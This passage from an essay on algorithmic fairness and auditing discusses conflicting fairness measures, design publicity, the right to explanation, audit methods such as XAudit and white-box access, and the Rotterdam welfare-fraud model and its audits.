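- Demographic parity requires the same refusal rate in every group. The bank fails this too, with 20% and 80%.

The bank could truthfully say that its decisions mean the same for everyone, while a critic could point out that a reliable applicant from group B is five times as likely to be refused. A real dispute of this kind arose over the COMPAS reoffending scores. The news organisation ProPublica showed that the scores violated equalised odds and accused the developer, Northpointe, of racial discrimination. Northpointe replied that the scores were calibrated.

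Better engineering could not have satisfied both sides. For any group, let p be the share who would default, t the share of those people whom the bank refuses, and f the share of reliable people whom it refuses. Then the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted is

v = p·t / [p·t + (1 − p)·f]

and rearranging gives

f = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − v) / v] · t

Calibration requires v to be the same in both groups, and equalised odds requires t and f to be the same. But p is 16% in group A and 34% in group B, so if v and t are the same in both groups, f must differ. The conflict disappears only in special cases, such as when both groups default equally often or the program makes no mistakes.

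If the bank dropped the postcode from its formula, all 200 applicants would get a loan. Demographic parity and equalised odds would then hold, but calibration would fail, because 16% of borrowers from group A and 34% from group B would default. Compared with the old rule, the bank would lend to 60 more people who repay and 40 more who don't. It would lose money on these extra loans if a default cost it more than one and a half times what it earns on a repaid loan. Whether it should accept such a loss depends on what a bank owes its applicants, and somebody has to decide that and give reasons.

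These measures also don't account for why borrowers default. Kusner and Loftus give the example of people with disabilities, who find it harder to repay a loan when employers discriminate against them. A bank could meet equalised odds and still pass that unfairness on. Kusner and Loftus recommend using causal models, which represent how one thing leads to another, to estimate how much past discrimination has affected repayment. But many causal models can fit the same data, so the estimate depends on assumptions that also need defending.

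### Making the design public

Loi and colleagues want operators to publish the choices behind a system, so that the public can debate them. They call this design publicity. It has four parts, which the bank might provide as follows:

| Part | What the bank might publish |
|---|---|
| value transparency | the program's goals and limits: to lend profitably without treating any group unfairly |
| translation transparency | how it measures them: "default" means falling 90 days behind within two years, and "unfairly" means failing calibration |
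| performance transparency | how well the program meets these measures, and on what data the bank tested it |
| consistency transparency | proof that the same formula scored every applicant |

They illustrate this with a stadium that uses face recognition to keep terrorists out. The vendor might state that it counts admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent spectator. Security experts could object that admitting a terrorist is far worse. Loi and colleagues welcome such objections. Operators have to declare their choices so that others can dispute and revise them, but they don't have to prove that the choices are right.

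In the health case, translation transparency would have shown that the system used next year's costs to measure need, and anyone could have questioned that choice. But the industry already knew that such models predicted costs, and judged their accuracy by how well they did so. A comparison of the scores with patients' actual health, by race, exposed the bias. Performance transparency therefore helps only if the operator reports the right comparisons, and an operator that has chosen a poor target may not think of them.

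Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether an operator used the same rule each time if the rule is secret or too complex to follow. Loi and colleagues report that technical methods can prove this consistency without revealing the rule. They think operators should announce and justify any retraining that changes a high-stakes model, because two identical applicants could otherwise get different results depending on when they applied.

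### Whether a justified rule justifies its mistakes

In the example with groups A and B, 60 of the 100 people the bank refuses would have repaid. Loi and colleagues claim that if a system's design is justified and the operator applies it consistently, all its decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions.

Loi and colleagues base this on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people's shares of goods are just if they result from just institutions, and that one should judge institutions by their general tendencies. No institution can predict perfectly how people will behave, partly because people are free to choose. Collecting more information could be expensive or invade people's privacy. Making exceptions would not help either. Loi and colleagues imagine a hospital that allocates a scarce life-saving treatment by lottery, but sets the lottery aside for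 the head physician's son. This exception fails to treat the other patients with equal respect, and if everybody could have one, the lottery would no longer serve its purpose.

This account is plausible for honest errors of prediction. If a well-tested and defensible rule excludes a reliable applicant, she is unlucky, but it is not obvious that the bank has wronged her. The account is harder to defend for three other kinds of mistake.

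Some mistakes come from false records. If the credit bureau has confused the woman who scored 0 with someone else, the bank has applied its rule consistently to a missed payment that never happened. The reasons for tolerating wrong predictions do not apply here, because the right information exists and is easy to check. Loi and colleagues could reply that a justified system must include a way to correct records, just as Rawls's institutions include courts. That seems right, but then the justification depends on a working appeals process as well as on applying the model consistently.

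A rule can also produce mistakes by design. Vredenburgh describes an Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earns $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six. The system would assign her $1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have had an income while she was out of work and entitled to benefits. The system applied this rule consistently and sent out many mistaken debt notices. Loi and colleagues can fairly say that such a rule was never justified. But an authority may believe its rule is justified until enough people complain, so it should not dismiss their complaints by citing the rule's supposed merits.

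Finally, similar systems may reject the same people every time. Kyle Behm, another of Vredenburgh's examples, applied in 2012 and 2013 for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for. Every application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint. One employer might be able to defend such a test by its overall accuracy. But if most employers use similar tests, the same person may be unable to find any work, whereas someone who loses one lottery still has a fair chance in the next. Rawls judged economic institutions together, so his theory gives a reason to count this effect even if each employer's rule looks acceptable on its own.

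### Evidence of acceptability

People who have to judge the bank's program could ask for several kinds of evidence:

| What they need to judge | Evidence the bank could provide |
|---|---|
| purpose | what the program should achieve, for whom, and what it predicts as a stand-in for that |
| errors and benefits | refusals, wrong refusals and defaults for each group |
| legal basis | which laws allow the bank to use these data for this purpose, and how it complies with equality law |
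| contestability | how many people appeal, how long it takes and how often the bank changes its decision |
| participation | whom the bank consulted before it chose the rule, and what it changed as a result |

This evidence can have more than one explanation. For example, few people may appeal because the decisions are good, or because applicants don't know that they can. A lawful program may also serve a purpose that people reject. Kusner and Loftus argue that some decisions are unsuitable for automation, and that a more accurate model for predicting crime would leave many of the ethical concerns about policing unresolved.

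They recommend developing models with the people the models are likely to affect, who are best placed to advise on difficult ethical questions and historical context. They cite the statistician Kristian Lum, who has invited people with experience of algorithmic decisions in criminal justice to speak at academic conferences. Residents of the postcode might know that many of them missed payments when a large local employer closed, which would make the bank's old records a poor guide. But residents who take part may still disagree. Some may want easier access to credit, and others may worry about neighbours taking on debts they can't repay.

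### The case for explaining decisions to individuals

People can contest a decision only if they know enough to see what might be wrong with it. Vredenburgh bases a moral right to explanation on this need. She argues that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and adapt their behaviour to the rules. This ability lets them influence the rules, plan their lives around them and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. The interest is strongest in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as the welfare system or the credit market. She thinks such institutions are neither fair nor legitimate without informed self-advocacy.

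One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs because of its results, and their colleagues could find nobody to explain why. Even if the model had been accurate, the teachers would have had grounds for complaint, because an employer that gives no reasons expects people to submit rather than treating them as able to assess its reasons and reply.

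But the explanations Vredenburgh has in mind are general descriptions of the rules and the main reasons for them, not attributions or counterfactuals about the model. Suppose an employer tells a job applicant that it rejected her because of her credit score. She probably won't know that employers treat credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that there is little reason to do so. To challenge the decision, she needs to know the rule and the reasons for it. Vredenburgh thinks people have a right to such descriptions, and to information about what tends to cause the outcomes that the rules reward, such as repaying a loan. She also wants experts to help them use this information for free. The content is close to design publicity, but under Vredenburgh's proposal each affected person can demand it.

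In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases such a right would be superfluous, impossible to fulfil or not the best way to achieve what its defenders want. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but think these cases are too rare to support a general right. The case of the woman with the false record partly supports their view, because she could find the error by checking her data. But she is more likely to check if the bank tells her that a missed payment counted against her.

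Cordasco and Véliz object in the *Journal of Business Ethics* that explanations must be reliable and open to independent checks to be useful for self-advocacy. These requirements can conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go, so requiring organisations to give such explanations in full would make their decisions worse. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation, though legality, fairness and trust can justify detailed explanations in particular settings. Their objection probably applies more to choosing a chief executive than to lending, where the bank can state in advance what it wants to predict.

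Buijsman thinks organisations can keep opaque systems and still explain their decisions if people do more than check the system's outputs. A loan officer who considers the score alongside other evidence can give her own reasons for refusing someone, even if nobody can fully explain the score. That would satisfy an applicant who wants reasons from a person, but the reasons would be incomplete if she had relied mostly on the score.

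Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people in general must be able to know how those in power govern them, and to challenge it if necessary. Opaque computer systems may make this impossible. On this view, those in power owe the public an explanation even if every applicant is content with her own result.

Vredenburgh acknowledges that an explanation is of little practical use without a way to appeal. To use a right to appeal, people also need to be able to tell whether they have a case. Her free experts could help with both, and because they would see many people's cases, they could also notice patterns that a single applicant could not. An adviser who saw enough letters from the bank would soon realise that the postcode mattered. But if the bank had refused 80 people from group A and 80 from group B, the adviser would still need the bank's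 figures on everyone who applied to discover that it refused one group at four times the rate of the other.

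## What a full audit adds

An auditor with the right powers can demand the bank's figures on everyone who applied. She can also choose her own questions, test the program on invented cases, and look at the people and organisations around it.

### The parts of an audit

An audit has six parts. For the bank's program they might be:

| Part | What it could contain |
|---|---|
| scope | the formula, the threshold, the credit bureau's records and the loan officers' work over one year |
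| criteria | the program refuses at most 15% of reliable applicants in any group, and the bank corrects false records within a month |
| access | the formula, all applications, repayment records, complaints and interviews with staff |
| evidence | error rates for each group, tests with altered applications, a sample of appeals |
| finding | the program refuses too many reliable applicants from group B |
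| remedy | drop the postcode, reopen past refusals and test again after six months |

A poor choice in one part of an audit can undermine the others. If the scope covers only the formula, no test will find the credit bureau's mix-ups. If the auditor gets the formula but no repayment records, she cannot check any criterion about wrong refusals.

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch government's spending watchdog, first developed a framework for auditing algorithms in consultation with many government bodies, and presented it in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). It then examined nine algorithms and reported the result in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The advice in its *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (2022) includes putting agreements with outside suppliers in writing, protecting data with proper IT controls, and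 checking for bias both during design and in use. Of these measures, only the bias checks concern how a model treats people.

Remedies have drawbacks too. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that after the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal budgets, staff had more manual work and got fewer warnings of possible misuse.

Explanation tools mostly help an auditor gather evidence. She can use them to decide which inputs to test and to check whether the bank's letters are faithful to the formula. They don't help set the criteria, and they seldom suggest a remedy for a fault outside the model.

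### Explanations as a shortcut

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model uses a particular input, but the owner will not show her the model. She can only send it cases and see the results. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) work out how many fewer cases she needs to send if the owner also returns an explanation with each result. They call a model sensitive to an input if changing only that input changes the result in at least one case.

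Without explanations, she can test pairs at random. The loan model has four pairs of applicants who differ only in their postcode, and it gives different decisions for one of them, the pair with low income and no missed payment. If she tests 11 random pairs, she has at least a 95% chance of finding it. If only one pair in a thousand got different decisions, she would need to test 2,995 for the same chance.

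Counterfactuals can reduce this to a single case if the model is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. The nearest case x′ with the other result then lies straight across the boundary from the original case x:

x′ − x = [(t − w·x) / ‖w‖²] · w

Here w is the list of weights and t is the threshold. The change to each input is proportional to its weight, so an input that doesn't change has a weight of zero.

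For example, a bank might grant a loan if 3·income − 4·missed payments + c·deprivation is at least 8, where income is in tens of thousands of euros and deprivation is an index for the applicant's neighbourhood. To find out whether c is zero, an auditor submits an application with an income of €10,000, five missed payments and an index of 2. The bank refuses it and reports that the nearest successful applicant would have an income of €40,000, one missed payment and an index of 2. The index is unchanged, so c is zero. If c were −1, the nearest successful applicant would have an index of about 0.96.

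It would also have proposed 0.85 of a missed payment, because the proof allows inputs to take any value. The auditor has to know in advance that the model is linear. The owner has to search all possible cases for the nearest one, measure distance in a straight line, and tell the truth.

Wachter and colleagues preferred a distance measure that tends to give explanations with few changed inputs, because these are easier to state. That measure would invalidate this test, since an input could stay the same just because changing another one gave a shorter distance. An input that affects decisions can also stay the same in the loan model, which is not linear and whose inputs have only two values each. One of the woman's two shortest routes to a loan was a clean record with a high income. An auditor who saw that this route left her postcode unchanged, and applied the rule for linear classifiers,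 would wrongly conclude that the bank ignores postcodes.

Yadav and colleagues also study anchors, which describe a region around a case where the result stays the same. In the worst case, the auditor learns nothing more from an anchor than from the result alone, because the region can extend away from the boundary she is looking for. Typical anchors were more useful in the experiments. On census data about income, an auditor with anchors estimated the model's weights more accurately than one without, using less than half as many queries.

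For decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, the explanation is the path a case takes. The auditor looks for the suspect input on the path. If it isn't there, she alters the case to explore another branch. In the worst case she has to explore the whole tree, but the averages over 1,000 runs were far lower. For the deepest trees they were:

| Data and input tested | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
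|---|---|---|---|
| income, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| forest cover, type of wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

The path method takes far less work than random testing, but it accepts weaker evidence. It stops as soon as it finds a path where the tree splits on sex, and a tree can split on sex and still give men and women the same answer. It is therefore worth confirming the result with two cases that differ only in sex.

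All of this assumes an honest owner. If the owner answers from a different model, the auditor cannot tell, so Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party who would answer her queries. If only the explanations are false, she can check them, but checking may take more queries than the explanations save. By their formula, estimating an anchor's precision to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples. With 299 random pairs and no explanations, she could rule out, with the same confidence, a model in which 1% of pairs get different results.

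### What auditors need to see

Yadav and colleagues limit their method to testable properties. A property is testable if any two models that give the same output for every input must either both have it or both lack it. Dependence on the postcode is testable in this sense, but the method can't cover whether the bank collected its data lawfully or whether anyone considered leaving the postcode out.

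In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make a broader case against relying on queries. They argue that an auditor with black-box access, who can only send inputs and read outputs, will struggle to generalize from a limited set of cases, cannot study the system's components separately, and may get misleading results. Explanations computed from queries alone are often unreliable. If she finds a fault, she can learn little from the outputs about its cause or how to fix it.

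"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors need two kinds of access beyond querying a system and seeing its outputs. With white-box access, auditors can use a model's weights, activations and gradients to search for failures much more efficiently than by trial and error. They can also train the model a little further to see whether it has abilities that earlier training only suppressed. With outside-the-box access, they can read the code, documentation, training data and results of internal tests.

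A company may fear that a full audit would leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work through a restricted remote connection or on the company's premises, under legal obligations like those auditors in other industries already accept.

Their argument is strongest for rare failures and for facts about how a system was developed. Access to a model's internals does not always help. In the AuditBench experiments with planted behaviours, the best tools used only inputs and outputs. With a model as small as the bank's, eight queries reveal every decision it can make. In that case, an auditor may learn more from documents about the model than from its weights.

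### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive *bijstand*, a benefit for people who can work but have no job and no remaining unemployment insurance. Dutch cities have to re-examine recipients periodically. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam chose some of them with a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture. The model gave each person a risk score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year on average. An investigation could mean a check of bank statements, or a home visit in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and demands for repayment.

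Three teams have examined this system, with different criteria and different access. In *Gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology", 2021), the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, looked at ethical safeguards. Journalists then analysed the model itself, as Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (2026), Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues used the published material to ask what better explanations could have prevented.

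The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, missed appointments, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. A gradient boosting machine made up of 500 small decision trees turned these into a score. Each tree was built to correct the errors of those before it.

The city's data scientists ranked the inputs by importance. Buszydlik and colleagues list the top five:

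1. age at the time of investigation
2. number of people sharing the recipient's living costs
3. number of missed appointments
4. number of skills recorded under "applying expertise"
5. number of contacts with the city about income

Age counted for nearly three times as much as the next input. But the ranking does not show whether being young or old raised the score, and few recipients could have guessed how the fourth item related to fraud.

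Buszydlik and colleagues tried a counterfactual method on the model to see what a recipient might learn about her own score. Some of the resulting explanations changed as many as 70 inputs. Each may have correctly identified changes that would have lowered the score, but nobody can act on 70 changes. Recipients also could not have asked for such an explanation at the time, because the city did not tell people that a model had selected them.

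### How well the model worked

The city's internal evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken some rule. If "more accurate" refers to the share of investigations that found a violation, then about 315 of every 1,000 people the model selected would have broken a rule, compared with 210 in a random draw. The city would have investigated the other 685 even though they had broken no rule. Braun and colleagues also obtained a graph of the trade-off between correct and false alarms, which ran close to the line for random selection. Margaret Mitchell, who proposed model cards, told them that the model was "essentially random guessing".

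The training data help to explain this. People under 27 make up almost 7% of recipients, so a representative dataset would have contained about 880 of them. The actual dataset contained 52, even though age was the model's most important input. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with a fifth of recipients in general. The city had found some of the people in the data through anonymous tips and others through campaigns against particular groups. If tips uncovered rule-breaking more often than campaigns did, and were more often about women, the model would have learned to rate women as higher risk even if men broke the rules just as often.

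There is also some doubt about what the model was supposed to predict. Recipients must report changes in their income or living situation, and the city told the journalists that it wanted to find out about such changes quickly. Someone who forgets a form may therefore look the same in the data as someone who hides a salary. FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union and a civil rights group campaigning against the model, wrote to the city council that risk profiling in social security mostly finds mistakes rather than fraud.

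Braun and colleagues tested for bias in two ways. First they compared the scores of real groups in the training data, such as men and women. Then they made copies of the data, changed one characteristic for everyone, and scored each copy. The second test isolates the effect of an input, much as Yadav and colleagues' pairs do. In both tests, they counted a person as high-risk if her score was above the cutoff for the top tenth of the training data.

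| Comparison | How much more likely to be high-risk |
|---|---|
| women and men, nothing else changed | 1.25 times |
| poor and good Dutch, nothing else changed | 2.22 times |
| recipients with and without money problems, as they are | more than 2 times |
| mothers with money problems and men with the opposite traits | almost 3 times |
| migrant mothers and single Dutch men | more than 5 times |

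The two tests can give quite different results. Parents were over-represented among high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7, but changing the data to make everyone the parent of one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap came from other things that parents have in common. By contrast, women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the real data but almost 0.02 higher when only gender changed, so differences in other inputs partly offset the effect of gender.

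These figures show that the model treated people differently, but not that it made more mistakes about some groups than others. To check that, the journalists would have needed to know who had actually broken the rules, and the city withheld this on privacy grounds. They also had to work with the model's own training data, and some of their altered profiles described unlikely people, such as a recipient over 60 with a small child.

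Even this access was exceptional. The journalists contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam gave them its model and code, after nearly two years. The city refused to release the training data, but it sent charts of the data in a web file whose source code contained the data themselves, without names or postcodes. The bias tests depended partly on this accidental release.

### What was wrong around the model

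Rekenkamer Rotterdam found that the city had no complete list of its algorithms and nobody with final responsibility for them. Developers and users did not coordinate enough, and the city did not check whether its algorithms did better than older methods. Nobody could trace which ethical choices the city had made in the welfare model. The audit office also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. According to FNV and Platform Burgerrechten, the audit office found no documentation of how the model worked.

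The model's code included a script to test whether people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among high scorers. The handbook for data scientists didn't mention the script, and the city confirmed to Braun and colleagues that nobody had used it. Even explaining every score might not have revealed that the script had gone unused.

Buszydlik and colleagues analyse such failings with a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. An analyst first defines the process that has to stay safe, in this case providing people with the benefits they are entitled to. She then maps who controls the process and what feedback they get. Finally, she looks for control actions that someone fails to take, takes at the wrong time, continues for too long or too short a time, or should not take at all.

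In Rotterdam, the controllers were the model and three teams of staff: consultants who interviewed recipients, a team that selected people for re-examination, and a team that carried out the re-examinations. The analysis identified five hazards, and for each one Buszydlik and colleagues asked what ideal explanations could do about it.

The first hazard is poor data. An outside advisory commission considers several of the 50 most important inputs unsuitable for profiling welfare recipients. People have to judge whether an input is too subjective or too loosely connected with the purpose. Explanations might encourage staff to think about this, but there are too many combinations of inputs to examine them all. The 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs. The journalists' profile of a struggling single mother combines about five inputs, and there are around 25 billion possible sets of five.

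A second hazard is that staff may misread the model's results. Staff were supposed to filter its selections, but they could hardly correct a bias they could not see. Explanations can help most with this hazard. A simpler imitation of the model, graphs of how inputs interact, or examples of typical and unusual cases could give staff a better idea of what the model does. None of these is complete, since an imitation differs from the model in some cases and graphs can cover only a few interactions.

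The third is secrecy. Recipients did not learn that a model had picked them, and it is unclear whether the investigators knew. The city could have ended the secrecy by disclosing that it used a model, which no explanation method can do, because people need to know that a model was involved before they can ask how it works.

Fourth, people who depend on a benefit for food and rent may be afraid to complain, and those who do complain find it hard to dispute a model's score, so the city may not learn of harm until long after it began. Buszydlik and colleagues think that advice on how to lower one's score, such as keeping appointments, could give recipients some control and encourage them to speak up. That seems right, but the advice could also make the model less accurate, because a recipient who follows it becomes less likely to be investigated whether or not she is entitled to her benefit.

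The last hazard is that the model learns too little from its mistakes. An investigation that finds nothing should make the city trust a person more, but if her circumstances stay the same, so does her high score. The city did investigate some people repeatedly. An explanation would only show such a person, correctly, that the model had picked her for the same reasons as last time. Buszydlik and colleagues consider a stricter threshold for people the city has already cleared, and small random changes to the data. They prefer a simpler solution, which is for staff to check how often the city has investigated someone before.

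They conclude that even ideal explanations could reasonably mitigate only two of the five hazards. They do not name the two, but their discussion suggests misread results and complaints. An interpretable model would not have removed the other three either, and even a simple formula with 315 inputs would have confused most recipients.

The count of "two out of five" depends on judgement, since other analysts might have drawn the system's boundaries differently and split or merged some of the hazards. Buszydlik and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the city declined an interview, so their map relies on public documents and some assumptions. They also say that generalising reliably from their case would require repeating the analysis elsewhere. But they regard Dutch public administration as a favourable setting, efficient and stable, and things still went wrong there. Secrecy and repeated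 investigations do not depend on the details of Rotterdam's model, so they could easily occur in other systems that select people for checks.

### What the city changed

Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. According to a news story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city did so after the auditors' findings. The city told Braun and colleagues that its own tests had found bias it could not remove, despite changing the selection of inputs four times. Both accounts may be true. The city also came to accept that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

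The city accepted all six of the audit office's recommendations. Wierenga, Verbeek and Al-Saqaff (2021), in *Governance voor de verantwoorde toepassing van hoog-risico-algoritmen in de gemeente Rotterdam*, a plan by the consultancy Berenschot, turned them into a procedure. It starts with three questions about each algorithm:

1. Is it impossible to explain fully and briefly to an average resident how it works?
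2. Does its result take effect without a person judging it first?
3. Could it lead the city to treat people or businesses unjustly?

If the answer to any of them is yes or uncertain, the algorithm counts as high-risk. Staff then have to describe it, list its risks, plan countermeasures and enter all this in a register. Under these rules the bank's loan formula would be high-risk too. It is easy to explain, which settles the first question, but it could still treat someone unjustly.

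The city council adopted a first version of the new rules in 2022. The municipality has since revised them in response to the audit office's reports, its own experience and the EU's AI Act (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025). The audit office had meanwhile carried out a second review, and its criticism was considerably milder than the first time, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI (deel 2)*.

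### Where audits fall short

An audit can only find what its criteria cover. FNV and Platform Burgerrechten complained that the Rotterdam audit office's guidelines dealt mainly with whether data were correct, not with whether a city should draw up lists of suspicious residents at all. The journalists measured how often the model flagged each group. Because they had no data on outcomes, they could not have determined whether a model that passed their test was good at finding fraud.

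Audits also go out of date. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and only 70% of the inputs were the same in 2020–2021 as in 2017–2018. The journalists point out that their results might have been different for an earlier version. Many systems get no audit. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom behind the Rotterdam investigation, that it had never audited its model for bias.

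New York City tried to solve this by making audits compulsory. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary. The law sets no pass mark, and it does not require the auditor to test whether the tool picks good employees or how it treats older or disabled candidates. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but one of them still chooses and pays the auditor.

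In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit results. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Almost all the published audits reported selection rates above the 80% rule of thumb. The tools may really produce such even selection rates, but an employer with a bad result also has an incentive to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

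Official reviews have not settled how many companies comply with the law. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

The EU's AI Act relies on a different kind of check, the conformity assessment, which a provider must complete before it puts a high-risk system on the market or into use. The provider has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For most uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits, the provider examines its own quality management and technical documentation without an outside body,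 but some biometric systems need an outside assessor.

These duties apply from the same dates as Article 13, which is December 2027 for credit scoring. A provider must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system, which partly solves the problem of outdated audits. External changes, such as a recession, do not trigger a new assessment, though providers must also monitor their systems in use.

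If the bank built its own lending program, it would be the provider and would carry out its own assessment. As the program's user, it would also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and tell the authorities the result. An applicant would not be entitled to see either assessment in full, and would depend on a regulator to check whether the bank had judged itself fairly.
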